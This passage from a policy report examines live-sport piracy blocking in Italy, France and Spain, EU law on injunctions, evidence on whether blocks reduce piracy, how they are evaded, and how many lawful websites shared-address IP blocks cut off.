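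The fine followed from Cloudflare's refusal to cooperate. In *Standing up for the open Internet*, Nemeroff and Terrell, writing for Cloudflare, explain that the company had resisted registering with the platform. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered it to block the listed names and addresses anyway. Cloudflare challenged the order in the regional administrative court of Lazio on five grounds, which Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* lists. They included the lack of a hearing and AGCOM's failure to check whether the reports were reliable or to weigh copyright against freedom of expression and of business. Cloudflare also argued that Portugal, where it has its legal seat, had jurisdiction.

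The court rejected the challenges to both the order and the fine as inadmissible or unfounded. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* dates the judgment to 24 June 2026, sixteen months after the order. Cloudflare said it would appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In its statement, which appears in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*, the company complained that private parties can block lawful content with no government supervision and no right of appeal.

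The complaint about appeals is fairly accurate for a shop whose shared address is blocked on a Saturday night, but it overstates the legal position. The owner of an address can apply to AGCOM, and a court had just heard Cloudflare's own case.

### France: a regulator between the league and the providers

French leagues, event organisers and broadcasters must first ask a judge for measures against services that show their competition without permission. Arcom then updates the order as new services appear. The rights holder reports an infringement, Arcom verifies it and the providers block the service. In 2023 the French telecoms federation and an association of sports rights holders signed a cooperation agreement with Arcom's support.

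Sommese and colleagues note that France has had few complaints about lawful sites being blocked, probably because French blocks always run for a limited time. The time limits could be the reason, but French officials have also reviewed the addresses, so the French experience alone cannot show which precaution did more good.

Arcom's weekly checks have made blocking slower. A bill that went to the French Senate in March 2025 proposed an automated platform that would update IP blocks in real time during an event and suspend them when it ended. This was still a proposal when the European Commission described it in November 2025. The law of 3 August 2026 provides for an automated system under Arcom's supervision, and in late November the system was due to start within weeks.

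How much of the old check survives will depend on what "supervision" by Arcom turns out to mean. If an official must approve every address, blocking will be limited by how fast the official can work. An official who watches the list during the match could withdraw a wrongly listed address within minutes, but one who reads a report on Monday would be too late to correct the weekend's mistakes. Even with the loosest supervision, French blocks would still rest on a judge's order and stop at the end of the match, whereas Italian blocks do neither.

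### Spain: one judgment, and the league supplies the addresses

LaLiga and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, part of the telecoms group Telefónica, obtained a judgment from Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona on 18 December 2024. It requires Spanish internet providers to block IP addresses linked to pirate streams during matches. The judge granted it partly on the basis that the measures would not harm third parties, according to TorrentFreak's *Judge Confirms LaLiga's Right to Block Cloudflare in Pursuit of IPTV Pirates*.

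TechRadar's *Cloudflare and La Liga's conflict deepens as piracy legal battle continues* reports that LaLiga employs around 50 analysts to look for pirated matches and supplies the addresses for blocking. The addresses do not go through a regulator before they reach the internet providers. One of those providers is Movistar, a Telefónica brand, so the group is on both sides of the order, much as BT was in London. Even so, the blocks made Movistar's own support forum unreachable in November 2026, according to Van der Sar in *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*.

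The London order targeted servers used almost entirely for streaming, whereas the Spanish lists regularly include shared Cloudflare addresses. LaLiga blames Cloudflare for this. The league's president, Javier Tebas, says the company knows how much sports piracy depends on its network and shields the pirates for profit. Cloudflare says it complies with lawful takedown requests, and accuses LaLiga of trying to control what Spaniards can see online. Even if Tebas is right, the people whose websites are blocked are mostly Cloudflare's customers, who have no say in how it treats pirates.

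Cloudflare and RootedCON, an association that runs a security conference in Madrid, asked the Barcelona court to annul the judgment. The court dismissed both requests in March 2025. LALIGA's *Commercial Court No. 6 of Barcelona upholds the judgment* (2025) quotes the main reason, which was that the applicants had not proved, identified or quantified any damage, or asked to present evidence of it. A claim for annulment required damage. The decision could not be appealed.

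This account of the reasoning comes from the winning side's press release. If it is accurate, the applicants made a poor case, since people all over Spain were complaining about unreachable websites and the applicants should have been able to find a shopkeeper willing to testify. Cloudflare objected that the court had relied on the order not targeting the company directly, and had ignored the harm to Cloudflare's customers. Both views have some merit. The judgment bound the internet providers and the blocking harmed website owners, but the parties arguing about it were a league, a CDN and a conference organiser.

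RootedCON then went to the Constitutional Court with a *recurso de amparo*, a complaint that someone's fundamental rights have been violated. Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional inadmite los recursos de amparo* (2026) reports RootedCON's argument that internet providers' voluntary compliance with a final judgment had violated privacy and the freedom of expression and information. On 27 November 2026, eighteen months after RootedCON had announced the appeal, three judges declined to hear it, saying in two short paragraphs that the case lacked the "special constitutional significance" that Spanish law requires. ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026) reports that the court also turned away Cloudflare's appeal.

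Spain's Constitutional Court refused to hear RootedCON's complaint without deciding whether the blocks are lawful. The refusal is weak evidence on that question because the court accepts almost no such complaints. El Español's *El TC bate el récord histórico de rechazo de demandas de amparo* (2026) reports that it accepted 59 out of 9,600, or 0.61%. RootedCON says it has exhausted its legal options in Spain. It may still be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights, but it has not said whether it will.

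The politicians have not settled the matter either. In October 2025 a committee of the Spanish Congress rejected a non-binding proposal to end IP blocking. *Tebas tiene coartada para seguir bloqueando internet durante el Mundial* (Bustos, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Congress wanted to ban the blocks, but *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?* (Camiña, 2026) reports that they were back for the new season. According to *El Gobierno y el Poder Judicial se lavan las manos* (Bustos, 2026), the government and the judiciary had both declined responsibility for the effect on third parties.

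In October 2026, Bustos reported in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante* that Olivier Maras, a consultant in the town of Pego, had lost access to his company for 115 hours. The complaint in the headline was that everyone knows what is happening and nobody fixes it.

### What EU law asks for

National courts approved the Italian and Spanish systems, but EU law limits what those courts may allow. The leading case is the Court of Justice's 2014 ruling on UPC Telekabel, an Austrian internet provider. Two film companies had sought an injunction requiring UPC to stop its customers from reaching a pirate site, by a method of its choice. The Court accepted this kind of order, with conditions.

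The measures must be "strictly targeted" to spare lawful users, and they must at least make the pirated material difficult to reach and seriously discourage people from trying. National law must also let internet users assert their rights in court once they know what the provider has done.

When a pirate stream shares an IP address with other services, the first two conditions conflict. Blocking the address stops the stream but also cuts off the other services, while leaving it open protects them and the pirate alike. Telekabel sets no limit on how many services may be cut off, but a block on a busy CDN address is hard to describe as strictly targeted. The European Commission accepts that IP blocks carry a greater risk of overblocking and that safeguards should be adapted to the method.

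The safeguards for live events are in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/1018 of 4 May 2023 on combating online piracy* (2023). It encourages member states to arrange that:

- blocks target internet locations "mainly dedicated" to unauthorised content;
- a judicial authority controls the way the list grows, and perhaps an independent national authority certifies it;
- anyone affected by an administrative authority's decision can appeal to a court;
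- rights holders regularly report addresses that pirates have stopped using, so that providers can unblock them;
- blocks take effect only while the event is live.

Italy's "predominantly" standard looks much less radical beside the Recommendation's "mainly dedicated". It is close to the London order's "sole or main purpose", though that order added a second condition about other substantial uses. Italy also allows appeals to the courts. It differs from the Recommendation mainly on duration, since almost every IP address stays on the list whether or not a match is on.

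Spain does better on duration but worse on control of the list, because the court approved the arrangement in advance and LaLiga has chosen the addresses since. Cloudflare's shared addresses are hardly "mainly dedicated" to piracy if one counts the websites that use them. France has come closest to certifying the list, although the new system may make that check less strict.

In public, the Commission has been fairly relaxed about wrongful blocking. Its 2025 assessment mentions complaints about both Piracy Shield and the LaLiga judgment, but concludes that reports of wrongly blocked content are very limited compared with the number of injunctions. That comparison is odd, because a single judgment can affect many websites. Stan reported that the LaLiga judgment had hit more than 500,000 lawful ones, a figure from a study that Cloudflare partly sponsored. People also have to know about a block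 to report it. The assessment states that it did not aim to judge whether national systems comply with the law. According to Sommese and colleagues, the Commission was more critical in its comments to the Italian government, where it raised the risk to lawful services from blanket blocks on shared addresses.

The Recommendation also asks member states to tell people who try to open a blocked service why it is blocked and where they can watch the event legally. But none of its safeguards involves notifying the owner of the blocked address. The London order of 2017 at least required a notice to the hosting company.

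### Is there time to check?

The case for acting first is strong because the pirates are often out of reach afterwards. Lorusso adds that AGCOM could not search the whole internet for pirate sites alone, so it makes sense to let rights holders do the searching. Rights holders told the Commission that they want faster systems, with more automation and orders that other countries recognise. An AI emergency would call for the same kind of advance authority.

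But advance authority still allows a check before each block. Sommese and colleagues counted 3,782 tickets over sixteen months, 38% of them on Sundays. That is about 20 tickets on an average Sunday, each with around 14 names and addresses, which a few trained people on duty could check. Tickets would probably bunch around kick-off, and the busiest day had 130, so some blocks would start later than they do now. A five-minute delay would still matter less than the thirty minutes that providers already have.

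Other checks can be automated. The Commission mentions lists of sites that nobody may block, and a good list would have flagged the Google address instantly. Before a block takes effect, software could also count how many other websites use the IP address. The researchers did something similar for the whole Italian list, using existing scans of the internet's domain names. Greece has moved part of the check to before the event. Its live procedure requires proof, or a strong likelihood, of large-scale infringement, and also an immediate and serious danger to the rights holder.

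Some intermediaries who responded to the Commission went further and asked for a court order behind every blocking measure, with courts or regulators monitoring the result. If one order can cover a whole season, this is roughly what France has. Requiring a new order for each address would be far too slow.

Review after the event could make up for a limited check beforehand, but only if the people who were cut off bring a case. That is unlikely with live blocks, because a block that ends with the match is much harder to notice than a permanent one, though it also does less harm. Suppose a customer cannot open a shop's website on Sunday evening and buys from somebody else. When the owner looks on Monday, the site works. The owner may never connect the lost sale with football, and has nothing to show a court that asks for proof of damage, as the one in Barcelona did. Even Cloudflare, which knew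 what was happening and could pay for lawyers, waited sixteen months for a first ruling in Italy.

The operator of a blocked AI service would at least know at once that someone had cut it off, but its customers might not. A clinic whose booking system runs on the blocked model would see an error message, much as Maras did, and would not know whether to call the software company, the AI company or the government.

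Prompt notices helped pirates to evade the London blocks, so rights holders have a reason to wait until after the match to send them. They have a much weaker reason never to send them, because a pirate whose British audience vanishes at kick-off can guess why. A notice on Monday might still help an operator who plans to use the same server the following weekend, but the league can look for the replacement, as it does every week. The league could easily tell the host or CDN which address it had blocked, when, and where to complain, and a business like the one in Pego would then have some evidence to take to a judge.

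## Do live blocks reduce piracy, and how are they evaded?

Live blocks cut viewers off from pirate servers, but nobody seems to have measured properly how many of those viewers then stop pirating. The best research on blocking instead covers the indefinite blocks that British internet providers imposed on pirate film and television websites between 2012 and 2014. Those blocks reduced piracy when they covered many sites at once. Most published figures on live blocks are counts of blocks or come from the leagues that asked for them, and surveys show little sign that sports piracy in Europe is falling.

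### What it means for a block to work

Blocking a pirate server during a match reduces traffic to that server, whatever its users do next. If a fan switches to another pirate stream, total piracy is unchanged. If the fan stops watching, piracy falls but no broadcaster gains a viewer. If the fan switches to a lawful service, lawful viewing rises, but revenue rises only if the fan pays for something new.

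A league that calls its blocks effective may mean fewer visits to the blocked service, less piracy overall, more lawful viewing or more revenue. Visits are the easiest of these to count because internet providers can see them, while the revenue that leagues want is the hardest to trace back to a block.

Blocking can increase lawful viewing without increasing revenue. The European Commission cites a French survey in which 65% of people who watched live events illegally already subscribed to at least one lawful sports service. Their main complaints were the cost of subscriptions and the way sport is split across different services. A block might send such a viewer back to a service they already pay for, which earns the broadcaster nothing extra, though it may stop some people from cancelling.

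### Britain's website blocks

In November 2014 the courts ordered six British internet providers to block 53 sites offering pirated films and television, bringing the total number of blocked sites to 93. In *Website Blocking Revisited*, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2016) studied the effects using data from a company that pays volunteers to let it track their internet use. The data covered 58,809 people from August 2014 to February 2015. The company sorted them into ten groups by how often they had visited the 53 sites in August and September. Most of them, 53,273, had made no visits, while the 426 heaviest users had averaged about 79 each.

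The blocks applied to all these people but could only inconvenience those who had been using the sites. If heavy users changed their habits more than light users and non-users did, the blocks were the likely reason. Visits to pirate, VPN and lawful sites all fell that winter, perhaps because the popular autumn series had ended. A simple before-and-after comparison would have mixed this fall with the effect of the blocks, but comparing heavy users with the others allowed for it.

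Visits to the blocked sites fell by almost 90%, from 86,735 in the three months before November to 10,474 in the three months after. The researchers estimated that total piracy fell by 22% among people who had used the sites and by 16% across the whole sample.

The researchers calculated the 22% by assuming that the blocks had caused the whole fall in visits to the 53 sites. They also assumed that none of those visits had moved to other pirate sites, because they had found no significant increase there. The 53 sites had accounted for about a quarter of the affected users' piracy, and removing 90% of a quarter gives roughly 22%. The finding that people did not move elsewhere rests on only ten groups observed before and after the blocks, so a modest shift to other sites could have gone unnoticed.

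Visits to lawful services funded by advertising, such as Channel 5, and to BBC iPlayer rose by 10% among affected users. Visits to subscription services such as Netflix rose by 6%. The first figure is fairly solid, but the second is weaker because, even if the blocks had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about one time in four. Across the whole sample, pirate visits fell by about 25,800 and lawful visits rose by about 2,275, or roughly one extra lawful visit for every eleven fewer pirate visits. The researchers regarded this as a minimum because they could not see film rentals, downloads or DVD sales. They also had no revenue figures.

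A later peer-reviewed paper, *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), used better data, with individual records for 24,620 people instead of ten group totals. It estimated that visits to paid streaming services rose by 7% to 12% after the 2014 blocks, and this time the result was statistically strong. Among people who had not visited any paid service in the three months before the blocks, those who had used the blocked sites most were the most likely to start visiting one afterwards. This suggests that some of them took out subscriptions, though the researchers had no payment records.

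The 2020 paper also compared the 2014 blocks with two earlier ones. The table below refers to torrent sites, which help people copy files from each other, and cyberlockers, which store files for download.

| | The Pirate Bay, 2012 | 19 sites, 2013 | 53 sites, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the blocked sites | Down 80–95% | Down 80–90% | Down 88% |
| Visits to other pirate sites | Torrent sites up | Cyberlockers down, torrent sites unclear | Down, by an uncertain amount |
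| Visits to VPN sites | Up | Up | No clear change |
| Visits to paid streaming services | No lasting change | Up | Up 7–12% |

Visits to the blocked sites fell by about 80% or more every time, including in 2012, when lawful services made no lasting gains. A large fall in visits to a blocked service therefore shows very little about what its users did instead.

The researchers attribute this to the effort of finding a pirate site that works and does not infect the computer. Most users of The Pirate Bay probably knew another site already. When 19 or 53 sites disappeared together, fewer people knew of a replacement, and some found it easier to use a paid service. Other research fits this explanation. A Dutch block on The Pirate Bay produced no lasting fall in piracy, and when the German authorities shut down Kino.to, a popular site that collected links to pirated films, new sites soon replaced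 it.

The 2012 result matters for orders against AI services because a person who loses one chatbot can open another. If a fault in one model is producing dangerous medical advice, moving its users to a competitor solves the problem. But if users are trying to write malware, they will keep trying on other services, so the order would have to cover several at once.

The British studies followed people for only three months after the blocks began. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, found no reliable estimate of how long the effects of blocking last. It calls the practical effects "limited and short-lived", because users learn to get round the blocks and the sites move. It also reports newer work by Danaher's team on website blocks in India and Brazil, where the gains in lawful viewing were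 fairly small, at 8.1% and 3.1% after two sets of Indian blocks and 5.2% after a Brazilian one.

Critics of blocking sometimes point out that the American film industry's trade association funds the Carnegie Mellon research centre behind the British studies, through an unrestricted gift. Danaher said in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* that the centre gets him industry data he could not otherwise see, with a guarantee that he can publish whatever he finds. The Pirate Bay result supports him, since a film studio is unlikely to have wanted it.

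### Would live sport be any different?

Live blocks might work better than these website blocks for some reasons and worse for others. Delay helps the league, because a fan who spends fifteen minutes looking for another stream misses a sixth of the match, while someone who wants a film can look for another site tomorrow.

Many people now watch pirated sport through IPTV, television sent over the internet, usually to an app or a box that the pirate sells with a cheap subscription. When a league blocks the server, the operator can point the app to a new one. The picture may freeze for a while, but the viewer does not have to search for anything. If the effort of searching pushed British users towards Netflix, IPTV removes much of that effort. The lawful alternative is also less tempting, because a fan may need several expensive subscriptions to follow one team, whereas Netflix offered a large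 catalogue at a low price. Marcus and colleagues mention the owner of a Spanish second-division club who complained that he needed several subscriptions to follow his own team's matches.

The tracking software in the British studies recorded visits to websites on personal computers. A similar study today would miss much of the piracy that live blocks are meant to stop.

### The evidence on live blocks

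The earliest claim of success comes from the Premier League's evidence, in its unopposed application of July 2017, that its first London order had been "very effective". That evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether "effective" meant that the providers had managed to block the listed servers or that fewer people had watched pirated matches.

LaLiga has claimed, based on its own figure, that piracy fell by 60% during one match. The audience for any match, lawful or not, depends on who is playing and what else is on. To show that blocking reduced piracy, the league would need to compare the match with similar ones that nobody blocked and count the people who moved to streams it had not found.

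The Canadian experts who reviewed the 2022 hockey blocks concluded in Rogers' report that the order had reduced access for at least 92,170 internet users. That total appears to be the sum of counts from four internet providers, each of which counted differently. More than half of it comes from one provider that could count connections only shortly before each game and during the first 15 to 25 minutes, before its blocks began. Another provider's system stopped counting at 300 connections per game and reached that limit at every game from 5 June onwards. The experts could not confirm that these users were looking for hockey.

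The report is still the best public evidence that the blocked servers had a real audience. It also describes a proper study, in which researchers would take anonymous samples of internet connections over a whole season and compare what people watched while blocks were on and while they were off. Live blocks suit this kind of study unusually well because they switch on and off several times a week, while lasting website blocks do so only once. An internet provider owned by a broadcaster could also check whether customers who ran into a block later subscribed, since it has both sets of records.

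The experts had said that six nights of blocking could not show what a longer and larger operation would achieve, but the Canadian court did not wait for a study of one. TorrentFreak's *Canada's Federal Court Grants NHL Pirate Streaming Blockade for 22/23 Season* reported that the court reviewed the experts' findings before it allowed blocking for a full hockey season.

The share of Italian adults who had watched pirated live sport was 15% in both 2023 and 2024, the first year of Italy's live blocking system, Piracy Shield. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite 'Piracy Shield' Blocking Efforts* takes these figures from annual surveys by the anti-piracy group FAPAV and the polling company Ipsos. Italy's system is the most aggressive in Europe, so it ought to show the clearest effect.

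That does not quite prove that nothing changed. The survey counted anyone who had pirated a live event at least once during the year, so someone who went from thirty illegal matches to three would be counted the same both times. Total acts of piracy fell by 8%, from 319 million to 295 million, but this includes films, series and software, and in 2024 Piracy Shield dealt with live sport. Italy had also introduced fines of up to €5,000 for people who watch pirated material, which could have caused some of the fall.

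In the same survey, 47% of pirates who had run into a block said in 2024 that they had then looked for a lawful alternative. That looks much better for blocking, but the figure was already 45% in 2023, before Piracy Shield started, and respondents may exaggerate their good behaviour. FAPAV's estimate of the losses to sport got worse, rising from €285 million to €350 million, but any such estimate depends on a guess about what pirates would have bought if they could not pirate.

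Researchers at the University of Padua tried to measure the traffic itself. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* describes how they did it:

- They worked out what lawful match streaming looked like in data from the university's network node, using traffic from the CDN that carries most of Sky's and DAZN's broadcasts.
- They then looked for traffic with a similar pattern coming from networks that contained blocked addresses.

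Suspected pirate traffic still surged at match times and sometimes reached the level of lawful traffic. The researchers concluded that Piracy Shield had shown "some effectiveness" but could not say how much. They did not study subscriptions, their data came from a single point in the Italian internet, and they had to infer which streams were illegal. They complained that the system disclosed too little for them to check how accurately or quickly it worked.

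### Counting blocks

EU countries reported 2,966 injunctions for the eighteen months to June 2025. Of these, 2,387 came from seven countries in 2024 and led to blocks on 41,720 domains and IP addresses. France blocked 8,505 domain names at Arcom's request between the start of 2022 and April 2025, according to Piracy Monitor's *ARCOM reports illegal sports site & domain blocking*.

The wide use of dynamic injunctions is weak evidence that they work, although the European Commission argues that it suggests they are an effective remedy. The number of blocks shows how hard rights holders are working, and it would rise if leagues wanted more blocking because it was succeeding or if they had to keep chasing pirates who moved. TorrentFreak made the same point about Piracy Shield, whose supporters had measured its success by the number of addresses on its blocklist.

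The Commission's 2025 assessment describes the level of web-based piracy of live events as stagnant. According to figures from the tracking company MUSO, visits to pirate websites peaked in October 2023, fell slightly during 2024 and peaked again in February and March 2025, roughly following the sporting calendar. Piracy might have grown without live blocks, so these figures do not show that the blocks failed. The Commission's graph also combines all 27 member states, so it does not compare the countries that use live blocks with those that do not.

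The figures for IPTV are less reliable because nobody could measure its audience directly. MUSO instead counted visits to the websites where people sign up, so a customer who signed up in 2023 and has watched every weekend since would not appear in the 2025 figures.

Other sources mostly point to growth:

- In Finland, Sweden, Norway and Denmark, more than 1.5 million households had illegal IPTV subscriptions in spring 2025, 16% more than a year earlier, according to a study by the research firm Mediavision.
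- Broadcasters told the Commission that infringements detected in Poland had risen from an average of 31 per match in 2023 to 69 in early 2025. This may partly reflect better detection.
- Bloomberg (2026) reported an estimate by the data firm Yield Sec that the ten largest pirate sports sites had drawn 1.6 billion views in the first half of 2025, well up on the year before.

None of these studies was designed to test live blocking, and each has gaps. But if live blocks consistently cut sports piracy by more than half, some of these figures should show it. The evidence better fits a small effect, or a moderate one that the growth of IPTV has hidden.

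### How operators get round a block

The simplest way to evade an IP address block is to move to another address. Sommese and colleagues had historical DNS records for 6,630 of the domain names on the Italian blocklist, and checked which IP addresses those names led to after the block. Of these names, 5,259 had adopted at least one new address, and 4,039 (61% of the 6,630) had adopted at least one that was not on the blocklist.

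The researchers are right to call this a potential evasion, because websites also change address for ordinary reasons. Moving to a new address helped only viewers whose resolver ignored the Italian list, since Italian providers' resolvers still refused to look up the name. The study also does not show how quickly the names moved. Speed matters a great deal for live sport, because a pirate who takes three minutes to find a new server loses very little of the match, while one who takes three days misses all of it.

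Some operators may have evaded Piracy Shield by using IPv6, the newer kind of IP address. The researchers found no sign that the system had blocked any IPv6 addresses, and about 24% of the blocked domain names began to lead to one only after their block. A single hosting company had supplied nearly a tenth of all the blocked IP addresses, from just fifteen small ranges, which suggests that its customers were switching from one neighbouring address to the next. About half of all the blocked addresses no longer responded when the researchers tested them, so some of the pirates had probably left.

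Operators also tell their customers how to get around blocks. During the Canadian hockey blocks, a pirate service called SelectHOST warned its users that they might lose some channels and offered instructions for bypassing the block.

The case of livetv.sx shows how quickly a blocked website can return. DAZN and the German Football League described it as the largest illegal sports streaming platform in Germany. Bird & Bird's *DNS blocking in practice* explains that they first had to persuade a court that the site consisted mainly of pirated material. In a sample, between 85% and 97% of the relevant content was unlawful. The Cologne Regional Court ruled in their favour on 22 April 2026, and internet providers introduced a DNS block in early May, just before the Champions League semi-final between Bayern Munich and Paris Saint-Germain. Within days, people could reach the site under another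 domain name.

This was a lasting block on a website, so it offers little evidence of how a live block on streaming servers would have fared. It may even have worked on the night of the semi-final, probably the one that mattered most to DAZN, but it proved weak afterwards. The law firm Bird & Bird advises rights holders to seek a way to extend a block to new domains without starting again in court, which a dynamic injunction provides.

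CUII, the body through which German providers and rights holders coordinate their blocks, says visits to the sites it has dealt with have fallen by up to 80%, which is the best result rather than the typical one. The figure also has the same weakness as the first row of the British table, because a site that moves to a new domain loses visitors at the old one even if they all follow it.

### How viewers get round a block

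A viewer can avoid a DNS block by switching to a different resolver, which is free and takes a few minutes. Many people do this unintentionally because some browsers now send encrypted DNS requests to a resolver that the browser maker chose. A VPN bypasses both DNS and IP blocks. DAZN and the German Football League themselves admitted that a VPN would defeat the livetv.sx block fairly easily.

It is less certain how many people bother to evade blocks. After the 2013 blocks in Britain, visits to VPN sites by the heaviest users of the blocked sites rose from 0.1 to 0.7 a month, according to Danaher and colleagues. These users had been visiting the blocked sites more than fifty times a month. The numbers understate VPN use, because one visit to a VPN company's site can be enough to set up a connection that the customer then uses every day, but most of the heavy users do not seem to have turned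 to VPNs. VPNs are much better known now than in 2013, and the figure could well be higher today.

A block can be useful without stopping everyone. If nine in ten viewers do not know how to change their DNS resolver, a DNS block will work on most of the audience. An operator who moves the stream to a new server is a bigger problem for the league, because the move restores access for every customer at once, including those who do not know how to get around a block.

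### Orders against DNS services, CDNs and VPNs

Leagues and regulators have tried to close these routes. In 2024 the Paris Judicial Court ordered alternative DNS providers to block pirate sites. In 2025 it extended its orders to CDNs and to proxy services, which can also hide a site's real address, and between May and July it added VPNs and illegal IPTV services.

In Italy, an October 2024 amendment to the anti-piracy law required VPN companies and public DNS resolvers to follow the Piracy Shield list wherever they are based. When Sommese and colleagues published their study in 2025, they knew of only one that had started to comply, Google's public resolver. Cloudflare refused, and AGCOM fined it.

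The Commission also lists Spain, describing the LaLiga judgment of December 2024 as an injunction against both CDNs and internet providers. That is hard to reconcile with the Barcelona court's later reasoning, which, according to Cloudflare, was that the order did not target the company directly.

When a British court blocked one pirate site, its users went to the others. Orders against public DNS resolvers and VPN companies face a similar problem. If a court orders three resolvers to block a site, a determined viewer can choose a fourth, and there are many VPN companies. Such orders may still work on people who use Google's resolver because somebody once recommended it and who have never thought about alternatives. They would probably work best if they covered most of the popular services at the same time.

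Orders against large DNS resolvers, CDNs and VPNs are also harder to carry out than orders against a national internet provider, whose customers are all in one country. These companies serve users in many countries from the same machines and, as Marcus and colleagues point out, have no built-in way to limit a block to one country. A company that receives a French order may have to build a way to do this, block the site for everybody or leave France.

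There is no good evidence yet on whether live blocking orders reduce piracy. The Commission said in November 2025 that the orders were too recent and that it did not have enough data to judge them.

Riccio (2026) still recommends stronger, faster and more uniform enforcement across the EU in *Countering online piracy of sports and broadcast in the EU*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. According to TechRadar's *EU study proposes 30-minute takedown of illegal streams*, this would include binding rules to block illegal streams within 30 minutes, with internet providers, CDNs and VPNs taking part.

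Marcus and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want authorities to stop using IP blocks, and leagues to make lawful viewing cheaper and easier to find. In an EU survey they cite, 43% of people who used illegal sources said lower prices might lead them to stop. They would also make rights holders contribute to the cost of blocking and pay for the damage when it goes wrong. This might also improve the evidence, because a league that had to pay for every address it listed would have a good reason to find out whether blocking works. In most of Europe a league pays little for each additional block, so its enthusiasm for blocking is weak evidence that blocking works.

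## How much lawful traffic do live blocks cut off?

When a block hits the wrong website, the harm falls on the website's owner, and the league that requested the block may never find out. Two groups of researchers have tried to count these sites. In Italy, Sommese and colleagues, most of them at the University of Twente, confirmed that 510 websites unrelated to streaming were still blocked in June 2025. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, studied Spain. Its *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* reports about 554,500 wrongly blocked domain names between January and June 2026, most of them cut off only around match times. Neither group could measure lost traffic, because nobody recorded how many people tried to open those sites during a block.

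### Shared addresses and second-hand ones

A browser connects to a site's IP address before it names the site it wants. On a shared server or a CDN, a pirate stream and a florist's shop can have the same address, and only the name distinguishes them. An internet provider that blocks the address drops the connection before the browser sends the name, so it blocks the florist's site too.

How many other sites share an address with a pirate site depends on the host. Amazon's cloud business mostly gives customers their own addresses, so blocking one tends to affect few other people. Cloudflare puts a great many customers behind a small pool of addresses. In TechRadar's *La Liga's war on piracy is breaking the internet in Spain*, Alissa Starzak, Cloudflare's head of public policy, said some addresses serve hundreds of thousands or even millions of domains. Camiña quoted a comparison with knocking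 out a neighbourhood's transformer to stop one illegal connection.

Addresses also pass to new customers, and in Italy the block usually stays in place when they do. Hosting companies reuse addresses when customers leave, and brokers lease whole ranges from one company to another. In *Live-Event Blocking at Scale*, Prado attributes much of the damage in Italy to this turnover combined with blocks that almost never end. Prado also worked on the Twente study, which found 453 addresses that came onto the leasing market only after the platform had blocked them. By June 2025, AGCOM had unblocked two of the 453.

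In early February 2024, Piracy Shield blocked an IP address that a Portuguese hosting company rented from Hetzner, a large German host. For 16 days that May, the block disrupted 325 domain names whose DNS records depended on the address, 169 of which also used it for email and web hosting. According to *Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025), the company noticed only when it lost email contact with its Italian customers. It asked Hetzner for a new address without knowing that Italy had blocked the old one.

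Blocked domain names can also get new owners. The Twente researchers found 119 names on the blocklist that somebody had registered again after the block began. These are less of a problem than recycled addresses, since blocking a name affects only its holder, but the new owner has just as little reason to suspect that a block against football piracy is why people can't reach the site.

### Italy: 510 sites that somebody looked at

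Sommese and colleagues used a leaked blocklist that came with a note describing its contents as random data. To test whether it was genuine, they checked the first 7,624 addresses by hand on AGCOM's lookup page, which has a CAPTCHA. The results closely matched those from an Italian internet provider's page, so they used that page for the rest. They confirmed 10,918 addresses, nearly all of which were still blocked.

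They then searched two collections of names for websites on those addresses. One was a research database that looks up the addresses of about 262 million domains every day. The other was a single scan of about 1.8 billion hostnames (full names such as shop.example.com) taken from public logs of websites' security certificates. They also looked for mail servers and for the servers that answer DNS lookups, because a website can fail when one of those disappears.

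The search found 7,114 hostnames that active blocks affected, excluding any that the platform had listed by name. For 6,712 of them, every address was on the blocklist. The researchers tried to open all 7,114 as websites, but only 1,931 responded. They inspected each of these and classified 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites. They could not classify the other 804, which included parked domains and pages that refused access.

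The 617 count in favour of the blocks, which caught more streaming sites than the rights holders had listed. But 508 of the 510 unrelated sites were at just 131 addresses, and blocking three of those addresses took down more than 60 sites each. AGCOM could therefore have restored nearly all the confirmed unrelated sites by unblocking about 1.2% of the addresses on its list.

Few of the 510 sites had much to do with Italy. English was the most common language, followed by French and Spanish, and 19 Albanian sites shared a single address. Nine sites were Italian, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a nunnery. Losing Italian visitors may not matter to a small shop in Lyon, but it might matter to a hotel there, and the researchers found hotels on the list.

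The affected domains stayed blocked for about 320 days on average, close to two thirds of the study's sixteen months. This count is incomplete for sites that were still blocked when the study ended.

The researchers call their numbers a lower bound, for good reasons:

- Their daily database covers about 80% of registered domains, and the certificate scan left out certificates issued before 2024.
- They tested whether a web page would load, so they could have missed failures in email, in databases and in the connections that software uses to reach other software.
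- They assumed that every name the platform had blocked directly was a pirate's.
- For past damage, they could count only addresses that were still on the blocklist. These had affected another 7,742 hostnames at some earlier time, including 665 that the researchers confirmed as unrelated to streaming.

The list also contained fifteen addresses belonging to three companies that protect websites against DDoS attacks, which flood a site with junk traffic to knock it offline. A site that moved to one of these companies during an attack could lose its Italian visitors. At one point the platform had also blocked a Google address that Telecom Italia was using to show people the page explaining that a site was blocked.

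### The Cloudflare and Google Drive incidents

In February 2024, less than a month after Piracy Shield began operating, a block on a single Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. That is more than twice the Twente study's total of past and present hostnames. The study's totals cannot include these websites because its historical count covers only blocks still in place in June 2025.

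In the Google Drive incident of October 2024, the rights holder had listed a domain name instead of an IP address. Blocking a domain name is usually more precise, but this one belonged to the system that delivers files for Google Drive and YouTube, which millions of people use.

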